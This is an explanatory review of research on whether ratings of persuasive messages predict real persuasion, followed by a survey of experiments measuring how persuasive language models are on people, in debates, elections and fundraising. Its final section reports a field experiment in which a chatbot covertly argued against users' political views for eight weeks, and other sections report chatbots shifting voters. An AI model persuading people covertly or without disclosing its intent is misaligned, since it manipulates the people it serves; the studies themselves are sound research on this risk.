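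Another solution is to have people choose between two messages, so that even a generous rater has to pick one. In *Embedding a Wiki Platform Within a Traditional Survey*, American adults chose between random pairs of arguments about legalising marijuana, and could add arguments of their own. But the result is only a ranking, so the top argument may still be poor.

The meaning of a high score also depends on what readers were asked. If the 300 readers were asked whether letter B was powerful and meaningful, the 5.5 shows that they admired it. If they were asked whether it made them want to register, the 5.5 shows that they felt or expected some effect on themselves. Both results are consistent with the critics' 3 out of 10 for the letter's reasons. Readers who already meant to register could also give a high score on either question, so a rating can't replace a control group.

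Ratings may be more useful for rejecting weak drafts than for choosing the best one. In its first tests, the UNC scale was most reliable for ratings from very low to about average, and less able to distinguish among the highest-rated messages. Baig and colleagues argue that a message needs adequate effects perceptions to change behaviour, although good ones don't guarantee change. Their data can't establish this, because they compared smokers with one another rather than testing whether poorly rated messages fail. A draft may also score badly because the panel dislikes its conclusion or its author, so a campaigner should find out who the raters were before rejecting it.

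## Do ratings of a message predict whether it persuades?

People who rate a message highly tend to agree with it. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that ratings are valuable for testing drafts before a campaign. In 2018 O'Keefe found that the higher-rated of two messages was also the more persuasive one in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

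Both findings can be correct because they concern different correlations. An individual-level correlation shows whether people who rate a message higher also agree with it more, or do more of what it recommends. Only a message-level correlation can help a campaign choose between drafts, because it shows whether messages with higher average ratings also have larger actual effects.

### The case for ratings

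The figure of 0.41 is higher than the correlations in the original data, because Dillard, Weber and Vail corrected it for measurement error. Unreliable scales make any correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the attitude scale)

If both scales had a reliability of 0.80, for example, correcting for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.33 to 0.41. The corrected figure better estimates how closely the two states of mind are related, but a campaigner has to work with the scores as measured.

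The outcome in these 40 results was a person's attitude, which is not the same as an actual effect. Studies that follow people over time have found weaker correlations. Noar and colleagues pooled six such studies of anti-smoking messages and found that ratings correlated at 0.26 with later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting behaviour. These correlations are harder to explain by people answering similar questions consistently in one sitting, but they don't show that the messages made anyone quit.

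People may also rate a message highly because it has already persuaded them. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, tested this in five studies with between 119 and 237 participants each. They fitted statistical models in which ratings influenced persuasion and models in which persuasion influenced ratings. All five studies favoured the models in which ratings influenced persuasion. However, the first two studies measured everything at a single point in time, which makes it hard to rule out a third factor that raises both the ratings and the attitudes.

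### Choosing the better of two messages

O'Keefe's 2018 review used studies that had both ratings and a measure of persuasion, such as attitude, intention or behaviour, for at least two messages. O'Keefe counted correct predictions in 151 message pairs. For each of 35 studies, O'Keefe also ranked the messages by average rating and by average outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The mean correlation was −0.053, effectively zero.

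The review doesn't prove that ratings are useless. If the 151 pairs were independent, the margin of error around the 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. The correlations are also rough, because in a study with only two messages a rank correlation can only be +1 or −1.

Even if the true figure is 58%, the benefit is small. A campaign would pick the better of two drafts 50% of the time by tossing a coin, 58% of the time by choosing the higher-rated draft, and 100% of the time with a perfect test. If ratings are wrong as often when the drafts differ greatly in persuasiveness as when they differ slightly, using them would give the campaign about a sixth of the gain that a perfect test would give over a coin toss.

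Small experiments can favor the less persuasive message by chance, but this probably explains only a little of the ratings' shortfall. Suppose each experiment had 161 participants, the median in O'Keefe and Hoeken's later review, and the messages differed by the typical *d* of 0.20. The better message would then do better in about 90% of experiments. Perfect ratings would agree with the results 90% of the time, and a score of 58% would imply a true accuracy of about 60%.

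### How the two correlations can differ

O'Keefe uses an invented example to show how much the two correlations can differ. In it, twelve people each read one of three messages. Each person has two scores, a rating of the message and a measure of persuasion such as attitude.

| Rating, outcome | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 52, 48 | 50, 50 | 48, 52 |
| Second reader | 62, 58 | 60, 60 | 58, 62 |
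| Third reader | 72, 68 | 70, 70 | 68, 72 |
| Fourth reader | 82, 78 | 80, 80 | 78, 82 |
| Average rating | 67 | 65 | 63 |
| Average outcome | 63 | 65 | 67 |

Ratings and outcomes have a correlation of 0.96 across the twelve people but −1 across the averages for the three messages. A campaign that chose message A because it has the highest average rating would choose the message with the lowest average outcome.

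The correlation of 0.96 comes almost entirely from differences among people who read the same message. To calculate a correlation, an analyst multiplies each person's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average outcome, and adds up the products. Here, differences among people who read the same message contribute 1,500 and differences between the messages contribute −32, for a total of 1,468. Dividing that by 1,532, the largest total possible for scores with this much spread, gives 0.96. Messages with higher average ratings tended to have lower average outcomes, but the messages differ so little from one another that this barely affects the correlation.

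Real messages usually differ little in their effects too. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the typical difference between two forms of a message was *r* = 0.10, so the choice of message accounted for about 1% of the variation in outcomes (0.10² = 0.01). Differences between messages can then add at most 0.10 to an individual-level correlation, even if they account for all the variation in ratings. Most of a correlation of 0.41 must therefore come from differences between people.

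In the example, message C is underrated: each of its readers has an outcome four points above their rating, while each reader of A has an outcome four points below theirs. A real letter might be underrated if, say, it put the link to the register in the first line. More readers would register, but few would mention the link as a reason to call the letter powerful or convincing.

In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, O'Keefe (2024) calls inferring one correlation from the other the atomistic fallacy. It is the reverse of the better-known ecological fallacy, which treats a pattern among groups, such as American states, as evidence about individuals. O'Keefe had made the same mistake in the 2018 review, which said that a strong correlation in data combined across messages would show that ratings could identify the better message. O'Keefe later quoted that passage as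 a particularly clear case of the error.

The two correlations have also differed in real data. O'Keefe cites two studies of charitable giving by J. Xu. In the first, people who felt more shame had stronger intentions to donate. In the second, which compared appeals, arousing shame was not associated with stronger intentions. A fundraiser who had seen only the first study might have concluded that arousing shame makes people more willing to donate.

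The example with twelve readers shows only that the correlations can differ, and O'Keefe says experiments are needed to find out whether they do. The 2018 review suggests that they often do, but some message-level results are more encouraging. For example, Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the policy arguments people picked as more persuasive also tended to change attitudes more. Their study had many more messages than most comparisons of drafts, and people chose between two arguments instead of scoring one at a time. Either feature might make judgements about messages more accurate.

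### Ratings may show who is ready to change

O'Keefe suggests that individual ratings partly measure how ready people are to do what the message recommends. For example, a smoker who has already set a date to quit might find a set of anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while another who has no intention of quitting finds the same advertisements stupid. If only the first has tried to quit six months later, their ratings predicted this correctly, even if the advertisements had no effect on either of them.

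Several findings fit this explanation. In a number of studies, smokers who already planned to quit, or had tried before, gave anti-smoking advertisements higher ratings. People who had received the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it more favourably than people who hadn't. The pattern also holds for messages that encourage an unhealthy habit. Frequent drinkers rated beer advertisements as more effective than people who drank less often did. In all these cases, the behaviour or the plan came before the message.

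*Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms* reports a trial in Vermont in which 569 adults aged 18 to 24 saw eight messages about either vaping or sun safety. In the full sample, the vaping messages had no detectable effect on beliefs about vaping, perceived harms or behaviour. But among people who saw them, those who rated them higher were less likely to say a month later that they intended to try cigarettes. Readiness could explain this correlation, though the messages might also have worked on a minority. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured intentions to try cigarettes although the messages were about vaping.

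If O'Keefe is right, ratings could still help a campaign decide whom to approach. For example, a health service might find that people under 30 rate every draft highly and infer that this group is close to registering.

Readiness explains why the individual-level correlation is positive, but not why ratings are so poor at predicting which messages persuade more. When researchers assign readers to messages at random, each message gets a similar mix of willing and unwilling readers, so any real difference in average ratings comes from the messages. It must be that some features, such as a moving story, raise a message's ratings more than they increase its effect, or that messages also persuade in ways readers don't notice.

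### The replies to O'Keefe

The same journal published three replies in 2018. In one, *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, Davis and Duke (2018) argued that the success of actual campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a campaign's success shows only that running its advertisements was better than not running them. The rejected drafts never ran, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse. Davis and others had also found that smokers who gave higher ratings to advertisements from Tips From Former Smokers, an American campaign, were more likely to try to quit later. But this result compares smokers with one another, and those who gave higher ratings may already have been more ready to quit.

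Noar and colleagues replied that studies in this field vary widely in their measures and designs. An average over many kinds of rating could hide one good scale among several bad ones. The best candidate is effects perceptions, which are ratings of what a message does to the reader. These are more closely related to behaviour than general praise is, which is a good reason to test such scales separately. But the comparisons that favour them are also mostly individual-level, so they aren't evidence that these scales can rank messages.

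Cappella defended ratings as reliable, valid and efficient. Few people dispute that they are efficient, and the better scales are reliable in that their items agree with one another. The most relevant evidence on validity comes from studies by Cappella and others that used a group's average ratings to predict individuals' responses. In one, each participant saw four anti-smoking advertisements drawn at random from a set of 100, then reported their intention to quit. Because the advertisements were chosen at random and rated by other people, a participant's own readiness to quit can't explain any link between the ratings and their intention.

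O'Keefe objects that the study can't reveal how effective any one advertisement was, because everyone saw four before answering. That is true of a simple comparison of averages. But each person's four advertisements were chosen at random, so people who got highly rated sets are comparable with people who got poorly rated ones. If the first group had stronger intentions, this would be evidence about the advertisements. The design is therefore closer to a message-level test than O'Keefe allows, although it measures intentions just after viewing and compares sets of advertisements instead of single ones.

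O'Keefe's criticism applies more clearly to other studies that researchers have cited in support of ratings. In one on HIV testing, all participants saw the same three advertisements and booklet, so the study could not rank one message against another. Another randomly assigned people to one of two messages but combined the groups for the analysis.

A study needs about 29 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between messages' ratings and their persuasive effects. It needs more if it measures each message's effect imprecisely.

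### Does the vaping trial settle the matter?

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) acknowledge O'Keefe's objection but cite a newer vaping trial by Ma and colleagues as evidence against it. Their paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, used ratings to test whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match a reader's personality. In three studies, people rated matching advertisements as more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. The conclusion that matching advertisements work better depends on whether ratings can rank messages by their actual effect.

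Ma and colleagues recruited 1,514 American adolescents who vaped or were open to trying it, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw advertisements about the health harms of vaping and another saw advertisements about addiction, all from The Real Cost, a US government campaign. The control group saw plain videos of narrated text on neutral subjects, such as how manufacturers make vaping devices. Participants watched three videos of about 30 seconds each in each of three weekly sessions, and answered a final survey a week later.

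The adolescents rated the videos on effects perceptions (for example, whether a video discouraged them from vaping) and message perceptions (for example, whether it was convincing). The outcome was their susceptibility to vaping, which was the average of their answers to three questions about whether they might vape, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Average score | Health harms | Addiction | Both campaign groups | Control |
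|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects perceptions, first session (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.80 | 3.89 | 2.91 |
| Message perceptions, first session (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 4.23 | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| Susceptibility, final survey (1 to 4) | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 2.36 |

The campaign's advertisements scored higher than the control videos on both scales, and the adolescents who saw the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping at the end (*d* = −0.17). Because the groups saw different messages, this comparison is message-level evidence. But it is an easy test, because a video about manufacturing gives viewers little reason to avoid vaping, and they would almost certainly notice that. Campaigners face a harder choice between finished advertisements that all argue for the same thing.

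The trial's comparison between the two sets of advertisements is the closest it comes to such a choice. Adolescents rated the health advertisements significantly higher on both scales. They were also slightly less susceptible after seeing them, as expected from the ratings, but the difference (*d* = −0.05) could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.25 between the campaign and the control group, so the trial was too small to show whether the higher-rated set worked better.

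Carrella and colleagues also rely on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate state. In the vaping trial, effects perceptions accounted for the whole effect of the advertisements and message perceptions for 17% of it. Analysts calculate such figures by multiplying the effect of the advertisements on the ratings by the relationship between ratings and susceptibility. Ma and colleagues controlled the first part by random assignment, but the second is a relationship among individuals, and readiness can inflate it. An adolescent who was already wary of vaping would probably rate the advertisements highly and remain wary. The analysis adjusted for demographic differences and previous exposure to the campaign, but not for susceptibility before the first video.

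Measuring the ratings weeks before the final outcome doesn't solve this problem, since the wariness may have existed before both. O'Keefe adds that mediation analysis addresses a different question. It can help explain why one message persuades more than another, once an experiment has shown that it does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine individual messages. Their trial is good evidence that the campaign worked and some evidence that effects perceptions are the better kind of rating, but it leaves O'Keefe's objection largely unanswered.

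### Forecasts by experts and the public

A campaign can ask people to predict which message will persuade others, instead of asking readers about their own reactions. Broockman and colleagues reported in 2024 that political practitioners and laypeople both barely beat chance at this task. Experience may help less than expected because campaigners rarely find out how a message they rejected would have done.

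Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, found that a checklist did better than experts in a study of printed advertisements. The checklist used 195 principles that Armstrong had drawn from earlier research, such as presenting both sides only when the message refutes strong opposing arguments, and not mixing rational and emotional appeals. Seventeen people with no special expertise trained themselves to use the checklist and rated how well each advertisement in 96 matched pairs followed the principles.

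The researchers then scored each advertisement by multiplying its ratings by weights and adding up the results. They fixed the weights in advance, giving more weight to broad strategy than to details such as a headline's punctuation, and more to principles with stronger evidence. Benjamin Franklin suggested a similar method in 1772 to the scientist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to take a new job. He told Priestley to list the considerations, judge how far each favoured either option and add them up.

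The checklist picked the more successful advertisement in 75% of pairs. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with 55% for people with some expertise in advertising and 59% for copy testing, which means trying out advertisements on consumers. With 96 pairs, the margin of error on the 59% is about ten points either way, so copy testing may have done no better than guessing. The 59% is close to the 58% that O'Keefe later found for ratings.

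However, this study measured an advertisement's success by how many people remembered it the next day. Remembering a message doesn't imply agreeing with it, as Petty and colleagues found in the exam experiment. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that recall is only a proxy for persuasion. They also chose advertisements for practical products that people think about before buying, because they expected the principles to work best for those products.

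The pairs of advertisements came from *Which Ad Pulled Best*, a series of books whose data Armstrong had already used to check 40 of the principles. That check led to only one minor deletion, so it probably didn't inflate the result much, but a fresh set of advertisements would have been a cleaner test. O'Keefe (2016), in *Evidence-based advertising using persuasion principles*, concluded that the study showed it is feasible to assess advertisements by checklist, but did not provide convincing evidence that the principles predict effectiveness.

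Hewitt and colleagues found no features of political advertisements that reliably went with larger effects on vote choice from one election to the next. A checklist might therefore be worse at predicting whether an advertisement persuades people than whether they remember it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that combining several people's judgements made predictions much more accurate. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, such as one judge's dislike of a photograph, but it can't correct an error that most judges share. If nearly everyone overestimates how well stories persuade, even the average of 300 judgements will be too high.

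### Using attitudes and intentions in place of behaviour

Researchers often measure attitudes or intentions because behaviour is expensive to track, and many defend this the way others defend ratings. O'Keefe quotes studies of contraceptive posters, cyberbullying and vaccination that measured intentions on the grounds that intentions predict behaviour. The evidence cited shows that people with stronger intentions are more likely to act, but it doesn't follow that the message with the larger effect on intentions will also have the larger effect on behaviour.

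For attitudes and intentions, though, the message-level evidence is favourable. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 317 studies and 22 ways of varying a message. Within studies, O'Keefe compared the difference between two messages on one outcome with their difference on another. For instance, if a story beat a plain message by 0.15 on intentions, O'Keefe would check whether it won by about as much on behaviour. As the first section reported, the differences were very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

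Attitudes may be a better guide to a message's persuasiveness than ratings, because people give their opinion of the issue instead of the message. In an experiment on the two organ donation letters, readers who rate letter B are judging the letter, while readers who say whether they intend to register are judging registration and may not mention the letter. If readers are randomly assigned to a letter and more readers of B than of A intend to register, either B persuaded more people or the difference is due to chance, whether or not anyone knows what influenced them.

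This evidence doesn't extend to every question that resembles an attitude measure. Carrella and colleagues defend their ratings partly by saying that the scale includes attitudes and intentions, with items such as "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". The first item measures an attitude towards the ad, and someone can like an ad without thinking any better of the party that paid for it. The second is about a small action.

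Measuring intentions also takes more people than collecting ratings. A few hundred readers are enough to give a letter a precise average rating, but an experiment needs about 780 readers to have a good chance of detecting a typical difference between two messages' effects on intentions.

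## How has the persuasiveness of language models been tested on people?

In the most demanding experiments so far, from 2025 and 2026, language models changed people's opinions more than debating champions did and raised more money than professional fundraisers. Many earlier studies found models only about as persuasive as people. The models have improved since then, but the studies also measured different things, and some only asked people what they thought of a text.

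### Ratings and rankings

OpenAI has tested its models on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. One example in the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, is the view that guests should take off their shoes by default. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts.

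Each human grader saw a post and a reply to it by either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen reply by a model would score higher than a randomly chosen reply by a person. For o1 and three other models, the chance was about 80% to 90%.

The models could not earn deltas because the people who had written the posts never saw their replies. The graders judged arguments aimed at somebody else, and their scores don't show whether their own views changed. The test therefore measures perceived quality, and it is good evidence that readers found the models' replies more persuasive than most human ones.

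The percentage also looks very different from typical differences in actual effect. If the scores were bell-shaped and equally spread, an 85% chance of scoring higher would imply a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Two messages whose actual effects differed by the typical *d* of 0.20 would produce a figure of only 56%. OpenAI's own summary was more cautious, describing o1's persuasion as "human-level" and no better than that of top human writers. OpenAI repeated this description for a later model in its *o3-mini system card*.

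In another of OpenAI's tests, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages by different models. A version of o1 without safety restrictions won 47.1% of its comparisons with the older GPT-4o. This test compares the models with each other but not with human writers. In two further tests, models tried to persuade GPT-4o, so the results provide no direct evidence about human audiences.

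Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked the same debaters in two ways. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models, each set up in three versions. They held 192 text debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. For the first ranking, 3,234 people compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The researchers turned the choices into a strength score, θ, for each debater, using the Bradley–Terry model:

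P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θ*i* / (e^θ*i* + e^θ*j*)

Two debaters with equal scores would each win half the time, and one with a lead of 1 would win 73% of the time.

The crowd ranked all nine versions of the models above all 13 students. The second ranking used the formal results of the debates, which a debater lost by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim. A student came first in this ranking, and students took five of the top ten places. The student the crowd had ranked last came tenth.

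The formal ranking doesn't prove that the students reasoned better, because a debater can avoid losing by refusing to concede. The models also judged for themselves whether they had conceded, and some may have been more willing to concede than others. Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the two rankings differed by more than chance. Neither ranking measures the readers' own opinions on healthcare or immigration, so neither can show which debater would change the most minds.

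### Asking for an opinion before and after

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published an early test that asked people for their views on the issue rather than on the text. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus and others had 3,832 people rate their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, read a short argument for it, and rate their agreement again. The researchers chose subjects on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. People who could win a bonus for being persuasive wrote some of the arguments, and Anthropic's models wrote the rest. Newer models tended to shift opinions more. The shift after arguments from the newest, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the shift after human arguments.

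People may change their answer out of politeness when asked again after reading an argument. To check for this, Anthropic showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and their answers barely changed. This is a weak check, because people who are certain of a fact have little reason to pretend otherwise. But politeness should affect answers about equally whether a human or a model wrote the argument, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than the size of either shift.

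The result is now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and its competitors were not professional persuaders.

Later experiments still ask people for their opinions before showing them a message, but also include a control group. Knowing these initial opinions makes an experiment more precise, because they account for much of the variation in people's final answers. If the initial and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, for example, adjusting for the initial answers reduces the unexplained variance to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its original size. An experiment that would have needed about 780 people to detect a typical difference between two messages would then need about 280.

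### Changing opinions in conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a written message, a persuader can answer the other person's objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West randomly assigned people to debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

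Carrella and colleagues report that when GPT-4 had access to personal information about the people it debated, their odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher than if they had debated a person. If half the people who debated a person had moved, the odds would be 1, and raising them to 1.817 would mean that about 65% moved, not that 81.7% more people did. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

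This experiment is evidence about actual effects, because the opponents were randomly assigned and the outcome was the participant's own opinion. But because no group skipped the debate, it measured only how persuasive the opponents were compared with each other. The human opponents were also ordinary participants.

Later experiments tested models on elections. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. Roughly one in ten participants in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that voting intentions can differ from actual votes.

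*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. For a campaign, existing advertisements are a more useful comparison than an argument written by a stranger recruited online. Because the models differed, a result for one may not apply to the others.

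### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human competitors. In their first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

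The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of humans moved opinions compared with the control group and how much further the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Recruited online, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
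| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had voted on which policies to discuss, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers compared them with the AI within each experiment. (The table's figure of 4.6 before coaching uses AI conversations from all three experiments.)

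Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could match the AI. Across the first two experiments, none of their 318 estimates for individual humans was above the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI.

However, the AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The lead was also larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy (8.7 points) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7), perhaps because the second group had less room to increase their support.

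These experiments are strong evidence that the models are better than skilled humans at changing strangers' stated opinions in a typed conversation. They don't show whether the models would do better than a debater speaking in person or a trusted friend.

### Money instead of opinions

The same models might not be as good at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information did less to produce political action. O'Keefe has evidence that attitudes are a good guide to which message will change behaviour more, but it comes from conventional messages, not conversations with AI.

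Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation would achieve. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The estimate that the AI was about three times as effective is less precise, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

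This experiment measured behaviour directly, but the stakes were low. Participants could give no more than £1, from money they had only just been promised. Canvassers who are good at talking to people may also be less effective when typing.

Participants also rated their conversation partner on 14 statements about ways of encouraging donations, such as arousing emotion or helping people plan what to do. The AI scored higher on all 14 and also raised more money. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced gave higher ratings on every statement. If so, the ratings don't show which technique raised the money.

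### How long the effects last

Most of these effects are measured within minutes. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points between five and ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

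The AI was therefore still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Some effect remained, which makes it less likely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

The election experiments had shorter follow-ups. According to Vanguard, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. An effect that fades could still matter if the conversation takes place the week before an election, or if people have such conversations repeatedly.

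### Does tailoring the message help?

A language model can write a different message for every voter, but findings conflict on whether this makes the messages more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their own personality. Carrella and colleagues found the same in three more studies.

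Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions and found no advantage to tailoring messages. In their experiment with 8,587 people, GPT-4's tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for its generic messages.

The difference of −1.4 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.226). The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the results are compatible with tailored messages being anywhere from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than generic ones. The experiment was large enough to suggest that a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely.

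The studies may disagree because tailoring makes people like a message more without changing more minds. But the studies also differed in other ways.

| | Carrella and colleagues | Hackenburg and Margetts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Ratings of the advertisement | Support for a policy |
| Messages | Real Facebook advertisements, selected with a language model | New messages written by GPT-4 |
| Tailored to | Openness to experience, a personality trait | Demographic and political information |
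| Compared with | Advertisements suited to the opposite personality | Generic messages |
| Who saw what | Each person rated both kinds | Different people read each kind |

The choice of comparison alone could produce the disagreement. Readers might, for example, rate a generic advertisement 3.0 out of 5, one that suits their personality 3.1 and one that suits the opposite personality 2.7. The matched advertisement then beats the mismatched one by 0.4, but 0.3 of that arises because the mismatched one scores below the generic one. A campaign that switched from generic to matched advertisements would gain only 0.1. Carrella and colleagues sharpened the contrast between matched and mismatched advertisements by recruiting only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness.

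The advertisements may also have differed in what they argued for. People high in openness tend to be more liberal, so an advertisement that suits them may promote a cause they already support. Carrella and colleagues removed the pictures and the advertiser's name, but readers could often have recognised the cause from the text. Since people tend to favour arguments for their own side, matched advertisements would then get higher ratings even if they changed nobody's mind.

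Other evidence makes it harder to attribute everything to the measure. Salvi and others measured opinions and found that GPT-4 did better in debates when it had personal information, although each comparison involved only about 300 people. Carrella and colleagues cite a review of over 700 experiments that found tailoring had an average effect of about *r* = 0.20 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. However, many kinds of tailoring have little to do with personality or politics, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average effect of only 0.073 for adapting messages to cultural values.

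The two sets of rating studies are also not fully independent, because Carrella and colleagues recruited people for two of their three studies who had taken part in the earlier surveys by Simchon and others. The third study used new participants and found the same advantage, so familiarity with the surveys probably doesn't explain it.

The measure may therefore explain the disagreement, but these studies can't establish this. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see a matched, mismatched or generic advertisement for the same policy, then ask them to rate the advertisement and give their opinion of the policy. If matching raised only the ratings, the measure would explain the disagreement. If matched advertisements did better than mismatched ones on both outcomes but no better than generic ones, the choice of comparison would explain it.

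The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts is the better guide for a campaign deciding whether to pay for tailoring, because it measured what the campaign wants to change and compared tailored messages with the generic ones the campaign would otherwise send.

### Does it matter if people know?

Labelling text as AI-written could make it less persuasive if readers trust machines less. Karinshak and others (2023), in *Working With AI to Persuade*, found that people rated pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3, an early language model, more highly than messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But people rated messages less favourably when a label attributed them to AI.

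Gallegos and others (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people's opinions changed.

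A label lowered ratings in the first study, but Gallegos and others found that a label didn't significantly affect attitudes or how accurate people thought the message was. The label may have mattered more in the first study because the subject was health, or because people had less experience of AI at the time. An experiment would have to find lower ratings and unchanged attitudes among the same readers to show that labels affect only ratings.

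Telling people what the AI is trying to do seems to have a larger effect than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure on 60 British policy issues where earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. A label identifying the chatbot as an AI had a small effect. A card shown before the conversation, disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions, reduced persuasion by an estimated 2.0 points or more on every issue.

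The estimates for different issues agree partly because the statistical method pulls each one towards the overall average. The researchers also chose the issues because persuasion on them was high, so disclosure may make less difference on others.

If disclosure weakens persuasion, a chatbot that hides its purpose might persuade better. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

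Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

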